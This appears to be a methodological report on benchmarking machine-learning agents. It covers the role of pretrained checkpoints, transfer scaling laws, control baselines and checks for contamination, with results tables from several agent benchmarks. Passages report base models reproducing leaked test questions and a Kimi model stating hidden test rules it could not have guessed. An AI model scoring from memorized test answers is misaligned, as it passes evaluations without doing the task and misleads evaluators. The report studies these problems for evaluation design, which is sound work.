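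Among the leading agents, Opus 5 avoided this by making each update larger, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol kept a more precise copy of the weights during training. The last two also trained only 1.5 billion of the model's 30 billion weights and still matched the human recipe, which trains all of them. Because the designers fixed both the checkpoint and the method, the task separates agents by whether their training system works, but it provides little evidence about whether an agent would choose reinforcement learning on its own.

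### Two vision networks and 80 minutes

Semantic segmentation is the only 1GC-7RC task with pretrained weights. Agents get 1,464 training photographs in which every pixel has a label such as dog, bicycle or background. Because 80 minutes is too short to train from scratch, Kampa and colleagues supply two small pretrained networks from the DINOv3 family, one convolutional and one a transformer. The agent has to design the part that turns the networks' features into a label for each pixel.

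The baseline script pairs the convolutional network with a simple design for that part and scores 0.660 on the overlap between predicted and correct labels. The table gives the results over five runs, with the standard deviation as the spread.

| Agent | Average | Spread | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.832 | 0.007 | 0.841 |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.807 | 0.034 | 0.832 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.805 | 0.022 | 0.836 |
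| GPT 5.5 | 0.786 | 0.023 | 0.807 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.730 | 0.043 | 0.781 |
| Qwen 3.6+ | 0.626 | 0.174 | 0.780 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.604 | 0.177 | 0.740 |

Agents that started from the same pretrained weights still scored differently. Their averages range from 0.604 to 0.832, a wider spread than on the same benchmark's image classification task, where agents start from random weights and average between 0.561 and 0.690. The two tasks use different metrics, so the ranges aren't strictly comparable, but there is no sign that sharing strong checkpoints made the scores more similar.

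Two agents averaged below the script they were given. Their best runs beat it comfortably, so they could use the networks well but didn't do so every time. One Qwen run produced no model. The agent had applied random color changes to the label images as well as the photographs, which crashed the program, and its corrected scripts didn't finish in time. The benchmark excludes failed runs, including this one, from the average.

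Sonnet 4.6 had the highest and most consistent scores. In its best run, it froze the pretrained network's weights and added a small, simple design on top. It also built the model to label each photograph three times, once as it is and once flipped in each direction, and average the answers. Kampa and colleagues credit this averaging with a lead of 0.034 over the runner-up, but Opus 4.6's best run was only 0.005 behind. Sonnet 4.6's average score, which was 0.025 higher than Opus 4.7's, is better evidence that it did well.

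### Which checkpoint to supply

A larger checkpoint raises every agent's score and can also change how the agents rank. In *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran the same three agent programs on both Qwen3 base models, with PostTrainBench's scoring and ten-hour limit. One program lets the agent work freely, as in PostTrainBench. AutoTrainess gives it a structured workflow. Their own program, SRO, has the agent list datasets and settings, then uses earlier results to choose the next combination to try. The table gives the average score on three tests (school math, science and Python functions) with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent's language model.

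| Model or agent program | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched base model | 11.6 | 30.6 |
| Free agent | 43.8 | 59.6 |
| AutoTrainess | 53.6 | 57.0 |
| SRO | 55.6 | 66.8 |
| Official model | 64.3 | 71.9 |

The free agent's model scores 15.8 points higher with the larger checkpoint because that checkpoint started 19 points higher. The agent improved the large model by 29.0 points and the small one by 32.2, so it didn't do better work with the larger checkpoint. A designer who switches to a larger checkpoint between two editions of a benchmark could easily mistake such a jump for progress by the agents.

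AutoTrainess beats the free agent by almost ten points on the small model and loses to it on the large one. The same reversal occurs when Liu and colleagues ask for a single model that does well on six tests. AutoTrainess then leads 45.1 to 37.1 on the small model and trails 38.4 to 40.8 on the large one. Liu and colleagues report one score for each combination, so chance may have contributed, but the repeated reversal is a reason not to rank agents on one checkpoint. SRO comes first in all four comparisons, though some of its lead may come from using half the test questions to choose its final model.

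A checkpoint's model family can matter more than its size. Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B are about the same size, but with examples in the prompt, Qwen answers 74.4% of the school math questions correctly and Gemma 6.0%. On Python functions, the figures are 67.7% and 0.5%. Even the smaller SmolLM3-3B answers 52.9% of the math questions correctly. The most likely reason is that some developers included more math and code in their pretraining data than others.

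Gemma can learn school math despite its low score. The four official models average 87%, so the official Gemma must score at least 48%, even if the other three scored 100%. An agent that brings Gemma to 50% has therefore taught it a great deal, while one that brings Qwen3-4B to 50% has made a model that does worse than the untrained one does when shown a few examples. When Liu and colleagues let GPT-5.4 work freely on Qwen3-4B, the resulting model scored 45.7% in school math, slightly above the 41.8% it started from but far below the 74.4% that the untouched model reached with a few examples.

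Some families' official versions are also easier to beat than others. The official Qwen3 models score 94% and 95% on function calling, so an agent has almost no room to do better, while Gemma's official model scores 67% and leaves plenty of room. The much-quoted win at function calling therefore depends on the choice of checkpoint as well as on the narrow target.

A checkpoint can also be too weak for the test. Llama-3.2-1B was too weak for the science questions, so a third of the mid-training score carried almost no information about the agents' work. A designer can check for this before testing any agents by scoring the untouched model with and without examples and comparing the results with those of an official version or a human recipe. The untouched model should already solve at least a few of the problems.

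Using several checkpoints from different families guards against a result that holds for only one of them, provided that the designer publishes the scores separately, because an average over Gemma and Qwen hides the differences described above. It also requires more runs. Rank and colleagues estimate that a single attempt by one agent at all 28 pairs of model and test costs up to $840 in GPU time, and they could afford three attempts only for the strongest agents.

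## Separating the agent's contribution from that of the weights

When an agent starts from a checkpoint, almost anyone using that checkpoint would have achieved part of the agent's score. A benchmark designer can roughly estimate that part from research on transfer, the benefit that training on one kind of data brings to a task on another. To get a reliable figure, the designer has to train a few extra models without an agent.

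### A checkpoint's worth in data

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, expressed the value of a checkpoint as an amount of data. They trained language models of many sizes to predict Python code, some from random weights and others from weights pretrained on ordinary text. For each pretrained model, they estimated how much more Python a from-scratch model of the same size would have needed to predict code equally well. This "effective data transferred" follows a simple formula:

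D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

- D_T is the effective data transferred, in characters of Python.
- D_F is the fine-tuning data, meaning the Python that the pretrained model trained on, also in characters.
- N is the number of weights in the model, leaving out those that encode its vocabulary and word positions.
- α determines how fast the benefit grows with the fine-tuning data. Hernandez and colleagues read a small α as a sign that the pretraining data resembles the new data.
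- β determines how fast the benefit grows with model size.
- k is a constant that sets the overall scale.

For pretraining on text, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. For a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, 300,000^0.18 is about 9.7 and 40,000,000^0.38 is about 774, so D_T is 19,000 × 9.7 × 774, or roughly 142 million characters. The checkpoint is equivalent to about 475 times as much Python as the model trained on.

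These constants reproduce the paper's other sample calculations to within about 5%. But for the 40-million-weight model, Hernandez and colleagues read a multiple of about 1,000 off their measured curves, twice what the formula gives. The formula describes a trend across many models and can be far off for a single one.

With ten times as much Python, the multiple in the example drops from 475 to 72. Dividing both sides of the formula by D_F shows why:

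D_T / D_F = k × N^β / (D_F)^(1 − α)

With α at 0.18, every tenfold increase in fine-tuning data divides the multiple by 10^0.82, or about 6.6.

The choice of checkpoint also matters. For models pretrained on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages, k is 210,000 and α is 0.096, which raises the multiple in the same example to about 1,800. In a free-choice task, an agent that downloaded this checkpoint instead of the text-only one would get nearly four times the benefit without training any differently.

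The formula applies only when data is scarce, which Hernandez and colleagues define as at most a tenth of the data a model needs to come within 1% of its best possible performance. With plenty of data, pretraining could do harm. Their smallest models, with about a million weights, predicted Python better when trained from random weights once they had more than 100 million characters to learn from. They call this ossification, because the pretrained weights seem too rigid to adapt. They tested only one type of network on one target, Python, and did not tune the training settings for that target.

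### Catching up by training longer

In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) asked whether a network without a checkpoint could catch up with a pretrained one by training for longer. They trained a standard object detector on 118,000 photographs from COCO, once from an ImageNet checkpoint and once from random weights. They measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding each object and drawing an accurate box around it.

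| Training steps | ImageNet checkpoint | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 180,000 | 40.3 | 36.8 |
| 270,000 | 40.8 | 39.5 |
| 360,000 | 40.9 | 40.6 |
| 450,000 | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| 540,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |

Starting from the pretrained checkpoint raised the score by 3.5 points after 180,000 training steps, a normal length for fine-tuning, but gave no advantage after 540,000. "Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training" attributes the early gap to the basic features that a network with random weights still has to learn.

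They then repeated the comparison with fewer photographs, using settings chosen to suit the pretrained network.

| Training photographs | ImageNet checkpoint | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

With 10,000 photographs, the from-scratch network still matched the pretrained one, though it took 220,000 steps rather than 60,000. With 3,500 photographs, it never caught up. With 1,000, tuning the settings for the from-scratch network raised its score from 3.5 to 5.4, still far below the pretrained network's score.

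The number of photographs is only a rough measure of how much data there is. He and colleagues trained on 15,000 photographs from PASCAL VOC, an older detection dataset, and the from-scratch network stayed five points behind the pretrained one (77.6 to 82.7) however long it trained. They suspect this is because VOC photographs contain about two labeled objects on average, compared with about seven in COCO.

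### Small datasets and short deadlines

Together, the two results suggest that the pretrained weights account for more of the score when the dataset is smaller and the time limit is shorter. In the transfer formula, the multiple grows as the amount of fine-tuning data shrinks. In the detection experiments, cutting the training time opened a gap between pretrained and from-scratch models that longer training would have closed. With only a few thousand photographs, the gap remained however long the models trained.

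Many agent benchmarks combine a small dataset with a short deadline, as the segmentation task in 1GC-7RC does. Pretrained weights probably supply a large part of every agent's score on that task. In *BiXFormer* (2025), a segmentation network that combines photographs with other sensor data had a mean score of 40.67% when it started from random weights and 55.39% when it started from ImageNet weights.

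The time limit also affects how a designer should read such a gap. He et al. warn that comparisons with a short training schedule can hide what a network trained from scratch can do. A 3.5-point gap after 180,000 steps measures the checkpoint's benefit under that limit, so the designer has to measure it again after changing the limit.

The formula expresses a checkpoint's value as an amount of data, but a designer usually wants it in benchmark points. The conversion depends on how fast the from-scratch score rises with more data, which differs from task to task. The designer can measure this by using a simple script to train a model from random weights on a tenth, a third and all of the data, then see where the pretrained model's score would fall on that curve.

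### Newer evidence for and against

Several recent studies fit the pattern that pretrained weights help more when data is scarce. *Tab2Visual* (2025) turns the rows of a table into pictures so that an image network can classify them. Starting from ImageNet weights raised the AUC by an average of 7.5% on the smaller datasets but only about 1% on the larger ones. In *Infrared Object Detection with Ultra Small ConvNets* (2025), several pretrained networks reached their best scores with about half the training images. Starting from random weights, the same networks needed all the images to come close to those scores. The advantage of pretraining faded for the smallest networks.

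Some studies also estimate how much training data it takes for the advantage of pretraining to disappear. *Cross-functional transferability in universal machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025) deals with models that predict the energies of materials and the forces on their atoms. A model pretrained on less accurate calculations, which take less compute, did better with 1,000 accurate examples than a model trained from scratch did with 10,000. If the trends for both models continue, the advantage would last until about 720,000 examples for energies and 317,000 for forces. For language models meant for a single language, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, found that fine-tuning a multilingual checkpoint usually gives better results below about 144 billion tokens of training, and starting from scratch does above about 283 billion. No agent benchmark comes near that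 much training, so an agent that trains from scratch is unlikely to catch up on such a task.

Pretraining doesn't always help most when labeled data is scarce. In *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) took ten networks designed for recordings of brain activity and trained each from both its pretrained weights and random ones. Pretraining raised the average score by only 0.4% with 2% of the labeled data, but by 8.2% with all of it. They suggest that the network needs enough labeled examples to learn how its general features relate to the task. The gap may also have been small because neither version learned much from so few examples.

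Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, fitted the 2021 formula to heart recordings and got very different constants. On three tasks close to the pretraining data, the exponent on the fine-tuning data was between 1.78 and 2.59, compared with 0.18 for Python. An exponent above 1 means the multiple grows as data is added. On a more distant task, detecting structural heart disease, the exponent was 0.42. The less similar task therefore had a smaller exponent, whereas Hernandez and colleagues took a small exponent as a sign of similarity. The exponent on model size was negative on all six tasks, so smaller models gained relatively more from pretraining. Li and colleagues fitted the formula to only one family of models, but their results are reason enough not to apply the 2021 constants to another field.

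In some fields, it is doubtful that the available checkpoints help at all. *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) compared large pretrained models for genomics, satellite images and time series with simple networks tuned and trained only on the task's own data. The simple networks matched or beat the pretrained ones. For heart recordings, by contrast, Li and colleagues found that the best pretrained model averaged 0.882 AUROC and the best from-scratch model 0.812. But they adjusted the pretrained models' settings for each dataset and used settings from earlier work for the from-scratch models, which probably widened the gap.

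For ordinary photographs and text, a designer can therefore assume that a checkpoint supplies more of the score when data is scarce, but the designer has to measure the checkpoint's contribution for medical signals, satellite images and other specialized data.

### Controls that need no agent

The easiest control is to score the checkpoint before the agent changes it. This works well for language models, which can attempt any question, especially with a few solved examples in the prompt, as in PostTrainBench. It rarely works for image networks, because a network that sorts photographs into ImageNet's categories cannot output new labels such as "cracked" or "intact".

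To estimate what a checkpoint contributes, a benchmark's designer can train a simple classifier on its frozen features. This takes minutes and involves almost no decisions, but it can underrate the checkpoint. In *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection*, Gharbage, Teulière and colleagues (2026) compared two checkpoints of the same network, one trained on ImageNet's labels and the other distilled from DINOv3, a newer model trained on unlabeled web images. With frozen weights, the DINOv3 checkpoint had no clear advantage. When they fine-tuned all the weights, it learned faster and scored higher on ordinary color images, though the ImageNet checkpoint stayed ahead on X-rays. A designer who relied on frozen features would have rated the two about equal on color images, and would have credited an agent that fine-tuned the DINOv3 checkpoint with points that came from the weights.

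A default fine-tuning script avoids this problem. The designer writes one script with standard settings before seeing any agent's results. The script can use the full time limit, unlike in 1GC-7RC's image classification task. The agent's score minus the script's score is then a fair estimate of what the agent added beyond routine fine-tuning.

Running the same script from random weights shows how much the checkpoint contributes without an agent. Chen and colleagues calculate this contribution as the average score after fine-tuning minus the average score of the same architecture trained from scratch. The from-scratch version may need changes to make the comparison fair. He and colleagues had to replace batch normalization, which rescales the numbers inside a network using averages over each batch of training images. Batch normalization works badly when memory limits the batch to a few images.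 Fine-tuning avoids the problem by reusing the averages from pretraining, but a network with random weights has none to reuse. A designer who overlooked this would get a very low from-scratch score and overestimate the checkpoint's contribution.

A tougher control replaces the agent with an ordinary search program that tries different settings within the same time limit. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite a comparison on tabular data in which advice from a language model gave no measurable improvement once the search program started from the same default settings. An agent that beats the default script but not the search program has shown more persistence in trying settings than judgment in choosing them.

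Controls need repeated runs as well. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka retrained a finished XGBoost program, its AUROC changed by only about 0.0002, so one run would be enough for that kind of model. Neural networks vary more, and the two researchers cite an experiment that fine-tuned one pretrained model 2,100 times, changing only the random seed, and got substantially different results.

### The same agents with and without checkpoints

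These controls show how much a checkpoint helps a script, but it may help an agent more or less. To measure how much it helps an agent, the designer has to run the same agents on the same tasks under both rules. The numbers in this table are invented to show what can be learned from such a paired design.

| | Random weights | Checkpoint | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default script | 50 | 80 | 30 |
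| Agent A | 66 | 84 | 18 |
| Agent B | 60 | 88 | 28 |

Agent A scores 6 points higher than agent B when both start from random weights, but 4 points lower when both start from the checkpoint. If a benchmark used only one of these rules, the choice of rule would determine which agent came out clearly ahead. Averaging the two columns gives 75 for A and 74 for B, which hides that the agents are good at different things.

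The table also shows why no single percentage can express the agent's share of a score. Agent A with the checkpoint scores 34 points more than the script does from random weights. If the designer credits the weights first, they account for 30 of those points and the agent for 4. If the designer credits the agent first, it accounts for 16 points and the weights for 18. Both calculations are correct, so the designer should publish all the scores in the table instead of a percentage.

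A swap like this is hard to establish with few runs. Suppose each agent's results have a standard deviation of 5 points and each score in the table is an average of five runs. The standard error of a lead is then about 3.2 points, so either agent's lead could be due to chance. The evidence for the swap is the difference between the two agents' gains from the checkpoint, 28 − 18 = 10 points. Its standard error is about 4.5 points, because it combines four averages instead of two. Twenty runs per score would halve both errors.

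The designer also has to decide what agents receive in the from-scratch half. Giving them the checkpoint's architecture with random weights isolates the value of the pretrained weights, as in Chen and colleagues' comparison. Letting agents choose any architecture in both halves measures the value of being allowed to use checkpoints, including the chance to use a better network design. Both halves should have the same time limit, and it should be long enough for a from-scratch model to learn something useful. No practical limit is long enough for a task such as following instructions, so the designer can compare a weak checkpoint with a strong one instead.

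This design doubles the number of runs, which is practical when the tasks are small. An agent takes at most seven hours to complete all seven tasks of 1GC-7RC on one graphics card, so five passes under each of the two rules would take at most 70 hours.

A non-exhaustive search of arXiv preprints found no study that ran the same agents on the same tasks both with pretrained checkpoints allowed and with training from scratch required. The closest comparison is the rerun by AutoDL's winning team, which tested pretrained and from-scratch versions of a single program.

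### A change of order in 1GC-7RC

1GC-7RC does have results for the same agents under both rules, but on different tasks, because only the segmentation task supplies checkpoints. Recomputing the average gain over the baselines from Kampa and colleagues' published scores, with and without segmentation, gives these results:

| Agent | All seven tasks | Without segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 0.302 | 0.315 |
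| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.293 | 0.298 |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.287 | 0.303 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.281 | 0.291 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.233 | 0.254 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.190 | 0.236 |
| Qwen 3.6+ | 0.188 | 0.228 |

Sonnet 4.6 leads GPT 5.5 overall on the seven tasks, but GPT 5.5 leads overall on the six from-scratch tasks. No other agents change places. This is weak evidence that Sonnet 4.6 is better at using checkpoints and GPT 5.5 at training from scratch.

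Sonnet 4.6 leads by 0.006 across seven tasks and GPT 5.5 by 0.005 across six, but both leads are well within chance. The spread of their runs implies standard errors of about 0.013 and 0.015 for the two differences, respectively. Sonnet 4.6's average on the Shakespeare task also rests on only three valid runs. If each agent is scored by its best run instead of its average, GPT 5.5 leads even across all seven tasks, 0.325 to 0.320.

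The order of the two agents also reverses if the designer drops image classification and keeps segmentation. GPT 5.5 then leads by 0.179 to 0.177, even though the image classification task comes with no checkpoints. When two agents' scores are this close, removing any task on which one of them did better can reverse their order.

Sonnet 4.6's lead over GPT 5.5 on segmentation, 0.832 to 0.786, is too large to be luck, but it may have little to do with the pretrained weights. The mirror-image averaging in Sonnet 4.6's best run would also work with a network trained from scratch. GPT 5.5 stopped after an average of 27 of the 80 minutes allowed, which may have lowered its score. Segmentation also differs from the other tasks in ways besides its starting weights.

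One could test this directly by giving the same agents the two DINOv3 networks with random weights and a longer time limit, then repeating the original task, with pretrained weights, under the same longer limit. A simpler test, which needs no agents, is to run the supplied baseline script from random weights. This would show how much of its 0.660 score comes from pretraining.

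## Checking whether test data or solutions were already known

Contamination can affect a score through the pretrained checkpoint or through the agent's own language model. The trained model starts with some of the answers if the checkpoint's pretraining data included the test items, and the agent starts with a good plan if its language model was trained on the winning solution. Requiring the agent to train from random weights removes only the first risk.

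A designer can check a checkpoint by comparing its training data with the test data. But the training data of the agent's language model is usually secret, so the designer has to look for signs of recall in the agent's code and behavior, or change the task and see whether the score falls.

### Overlap between pretraining data and test data

A checkpoint's pretraining data may contain the test inputs with their labels, the inputs without labels, or only similar examples. A checkpoint is useful because it has learned from similar examples, so they don't count as contamination.

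| Scored data | Checkpoint | What the checkpoint trained on | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds in MLE-bench | ImageNet networks | Almost certainly the test photographs and their labels | Match the test files against ImageNet |
| TinyImageNet | ImageNet networks | The same categories, possibly the scored photographs too | Shrink ImageNet's training photographs to 64 pixels and look for matches |
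| Segmentation photographs in 1GC-7RC | DINOv3 networks | Possibly the photographs, without the pixel labels | Search the pretraining images, if the developer releases them |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets (cat and dog breeds) | ImageNet networks | Similar photographs with nearly the same labels | Compare the lists of categories |
| Toxic comments in MLE-bench | Public toxicity classifiers | Depends on the classifier | Find out which of the competition's files its developer used |

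The dog-breed competition, one of the 22 in the Lite set, is the best-documented case. *Dog Breed Identification (ImageNet Dogs) on Kaggle*, a section of the Dive into Deep Learning textbook, describes the competition's data as a subset of ImageNet. The photographs appear to be those of Stanford Dogs, a research dataset built from ImageNet. Chan and colleagues count 20,579 photographs in the original competition, Voxel51's *Dataset Card for StanfordDogs* lists 20,580, and both sets cover 120 breeds. MLE-bench tests agents on about a tenth of the competition's training photographs, so an agent that downloads an ordinary ImageNet network almost certainly gets one already trained on those photographs and their correct breeds.

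Sermanet, Frome and Real (2014), in *Attention for Fine-Grained Categorization*, measured the effect of this overlap by removing the Stanford Dogs test and validation photographs from ImageNet before pretraining. Their standard network, GoogLeNet, lost 3% accuracy compared with pretraining on the full set. Some of that loss may come from pretraining on about 11,000 fewer dog pictures. The effect is modest, but it could decide a medal in a close competition. The human contestants probably used ImageNet networks too, which would have raised the medal thresholds and partly offset the agents' advantage.

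*Top-Down Saliency Detection Driven by Visual Classification* (2017) goes further and removes all 120 breeds from ImageNet before pretraining. This also removes the similar examples, so the score measures how well a network adapts to animals it has no labeled pictures of. Either way, the designer has to pretrain a new checkpoint, which takes far more compute than downloading one.

TinyImageNet is also drawn from ImageNet, but Kampa and colleagues don't specify which part of ImageNet the 10,000 scored photographs come from. Their task starts from random weights, so the trained model can't benefit from any overlap between those photographs and pretraining data. A designer who offers a version with pretrained checkpoints would have to find out which part the photographs come from.

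Pretraining on pictures that resemble the test data helps much less when the labels don't match. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) notes that ImageNet has 12,455 car photographs, more than the Stanford Cars dataset, but sorts them into 10 broad types instead of 196 makes and models. Pretraining on ImageNet improved accuracy on Stanford Cars surprisingly little, and on a similar dataset of aircraft it raised accuracy only from 88.8% to 89.0%. On Stanford Dogs, where the labels do match, *Towards Fine-grained Visual Representations by Combining Contrastive Learning with Image Reconstruction* (2021) found that a network pretrained on ImageNet labels clearly beat networks pretrained without labels, and attributed the lead to the overlap. A designer should therefore compare the labels as well as the pictures.

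For the toxic-comment competition, MLE-bench uses the original test comments, whose labels became public after the competition. The competition's comments are an obvious choice of training data for a toxicity classifier. An agent that downloads a classifier trained on the 159,571 training comments has little work left to do, but the classifier has learned from the test answers only if it was also trained on the released test labels.

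For many competitions, Chan and colleagues made a new test set for MLE-bench from Kaggle's public training data. If a contestant trained a model on all of that data and then shared the model, it has been trained on MLE-bench's test items and their labels. That model is contaminated for use in MLE-bench, even though it would have been a legitimate entry on Kaggle.

### Test questions inside base models

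Language-model checkpoints train on so much text that a designer can rarely search all of it. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, found a check that needs only the model itself:

1. They give a base model a few solved examples and one test question, as in an ordinary evaluation.
2. They let it keep writing after it has answered. A base model usually continues with more questions in the same format.
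3. They compare those questions with the rest of the test set, leaving out everything that was in the prompt. A question counts as leaked only if the model reproduces it in full, with any answer options and the correct answer. Differences in capitalization and spacing don't matter.

One model reproduced a programming problem, including the misspelling "examble" in the original. The table shows results for three tests that PostTrainBench also uses, followed by each model's average over all 20 tests.

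| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (Python functions), leaked | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| GSM8K (school math), leaked | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science), leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| Average score | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
| Average score with leaked items marked wrong | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

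The adjustment moves Baidu's ERNIE model from first place to last. But the adjusted score is a lower limit on what ERNIE can do, because it assumes that the model could not have solved any of the leaked questions. On school math, ERNIE gets about 92% of the leaked questions right and about 86% of the others, so it may well be good at the subject. It may also have trained on questions that it didn't write out. Qin and colleagues note that even a model that writes out no test questions may still have trained on some.

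The check can also produce false positives. All four models appeared to leak 13 to 14% of WinoGrande, a test made of paired sentences that differ by one word. A model given one sentence of a pair can infer the other.

In a fixed-checkpoint task, a contaminated base model gives no agent an advantage over the others, but it changes what their scores mean. Subtracting the untouched model's score doesn't fully correct for this, because the model may have memorized the right answer in pretraining but write it in a form that the harness rejects. An agent that teaches the model the right format then gets credit for the memorized answer. Qin and colleagues did not test the four base models that PostTrainBench supplies, so the benchmark's designers would have to test them.

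### MLE-bench's tests of 2024

When they released MLE-bench, Chan and colleagues ran two experiments to find out whether GPT-4o owed its medals to its memory of old competitions. The first measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts, which are usually by the winners. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the text before it, and these probabilities tend to be higher for text it trained on. For a document of *T* tokens,

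familiarity = (1/T) Σ_t p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1))

Here x_t is the token at position *t*. Familiarity with a competition did not correlate with GPT-4o's score on it.

In the second experiment, they rewrote all 75 task descriptions to hide their origin, removing the competition's name and every mention of Kaggle. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of attempts with the disguised descriptions and 8.5% with the originals.

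Language models can also memorize parts of a Kaggle dataset, as well as descriptions of solutions. When given the first few rows of the dataset for Kaggle's Titanic competition, which is not in MLE-bench, GPT-4's base model could reproduce several more.

They also found that agents won medals in competitions from 2013 to 2022 but struggled with later ones. This could be because of contamination, since older competitions have had more time to enter training data, or because the later competitions are often harder.

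These experiments are weak evidence about current agents. GPT-4o produced a valid submission in only 55% of its attempts, and an agent that can't get its code to run gains little from remembering the winning solutions. By March 2026, the best reported medal rate was about nine times GPT-4o's, so current agents can act on what they remember.

The disguise test could also have missed an effect of about two points, or roughly a quarter of GPT-4o's medals, given its standard errors of 0.6 and 1.0 points.

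The disguise was weak as well. In a competition on predicting the magnetic interaction between pairs of atoms, the rewritten description kept the original file names and the column name "scalar_coupling_constant". A current language model would probably recognize the competition from those alone. Disguising a task more thoroughly can make the instructions unclear, which can lower the score too. *ML2B* (2025), a benchmark that also draws on Kaggle, reports format failures with disguised descriptions in five of the ten competitions that it shares with MLE-bench.

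Chan and colleagues make "no guarantees about future models" in the paper. In their conference slides, they list contamination as "still a worry".

### Newer checks for recalled solutions

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (October 2026) contains the most thorough recent check of MLE-bench tasks. It compares the code of an agent called Malena with 1,350 human solutions to 30 competitions. Chan and colleagues had earlier measured how much of two files' combined code appeared in both, which can miss a short program copied from a long notebook. The newer check measures how much of the shorter file appears in the longer one.

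None of the 924,750 pairs of agent and human code looked copied. A pair was flagged only if it shared more code, and a longer unbroken stretch of it, than 95% of pairs of human solutions. Only about 62,000 of the pairs came from the same competition, but that is still a large sample. A second comparison, based on the code's meaning instead of its exact wording, also found no unusually close matches.

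*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* also uses agents' behavior to check for memorization. A language model that had memorized a solution should be able to write it out in a single reply, yet agents that could run and revise their code did much better than models that replied only once. This makes word-for-word recall unlikely. It is not evidence against recall of the winning strategy alone, because an agent that remembered only the strategy would still have to write, test and debug its own version.

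In one competition on grading eye disease from photographs, two agents with different language models retrained their networks on an ensemble's soft predictions for unlabeled images. No other agent program in the comparison did this. Both agents may have worked out this method from the data or remembered it from a forum post. Comparing their code can't distinguish these explanations, because each agent wrote its own version.

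Nam and colleagues ran a looser check on MLE-STAR by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare each final solution with the competition's top discussion posts. Gemini judged all the solutions sufficiently novel. But the researchers had asked it whether the solution "just copy and pastes" the post, so a solution that used a post's strategy with newly written code would probably pass.

Stronger evidence of recall comes from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks scored by hidden tests. One task is to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, with no vocal ranges given. When Qin and colleagues prompted Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden test checks, which it could hardly have guessed. In ordinary runs, it stated hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, while the earlier Kimi K3 did so on 1. Another language model counted these cases, so the exact numbers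 are uncertain.

Qin and colleagues also compared scores on 89 familiar programming tasks with scores on altered versions of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score dropped from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. The altered tasks may be harder, which would explain part of the drop.

Designers of machine-learning tasks can borrow both methods. They can search the agent's log for details the agent was never given, such as the winning team's architecture or a known flaw in the data. They can also change the task so that a remembered solution no longer works well, for example by using a different metric or merging some categories. A human expert or a fixed script should then attempt the original and changed versions, to show how much harder the change made the task.

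### Recipes for famous datasets

An agent that must start from random weights can still recall a training recipe, and the datasets in 1GC-7RC are all well known. For the Shakespeare task, the open-source project nanoGPT publishes a recipe for the same text, with a result equivalent to 2.120 bits per character. The two best agents did slightly better, averaging 2.086 and 2.096, but both kept nanoGPT's standard architecture and tuned it, so it is unclear how much of their performance came from remembering nanoGPT.

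Kampa and colleagues found that agents did better on common kinds of task, such as classifying text and photographs, than on rarer ones. They think this fits the hypothesis that agents draw on "memorized patterns from pretraining" instead of working out each problem from basic principles.

Their results support this only weakly. One of their two examples of a rarer task is segmentation "from scratch", but the task supplies pretrained networks. The other is the molecule task, where the best agent averaged 0.778 against a published record of 0.848. An ensemble of models with about 993 million weights in total set that record, and nobody could expect an agent to match it in an hour on one GPU. The hypothesis may still be right, but testing it would require familiar and unfamiliar datasets of similar difficulty.

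Defenders of such tasks can reply that knowing recipes is part of being an expert. A human engineer asked to train a small language model would also start from a design like nanoGPT's, with good reason. Kampa and colleagues set out to measure this kind of knowledge, so by their standard an agent that recalls a good recipe deserves its score.

This reply is convincing for recipes that work on many datasets. An agent that has learned that small networks need strong regularization when data is scarce can use this on the next dataset too. But if it has only memorized which step size and dropout rate worked best on this particular text, its score will overstate how well it does elsewhere. A designer can test for this by replacing the dataset with an unfamiliar one of the same kind and size, such as plays by an obscure author. An agent with general knowledge should improve on the baseline about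 as much as before. Kampa and colleagues did not run this comparison, so their scores may reflect both kinds of recall.

### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to choose datasets that few people use elsewhere. Chan and colleagues made this one of their selection criteria and left out famous datasets such as MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They still included the dog-breed competition, which suggests that designers should check where a dataset's files came from as well as whether its name is well known. An obscure dataset also has few published results, so the designer has to build a good reference solution.

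Making a new test split from public data, as Chan and colleagues often did, is nearly as easy. It keeps the answers out of the agent's folder, but it doesn't keep them out of the training data of language models and shared checkpoints. It can make contamination worse, because it turns data with public labels into test data.

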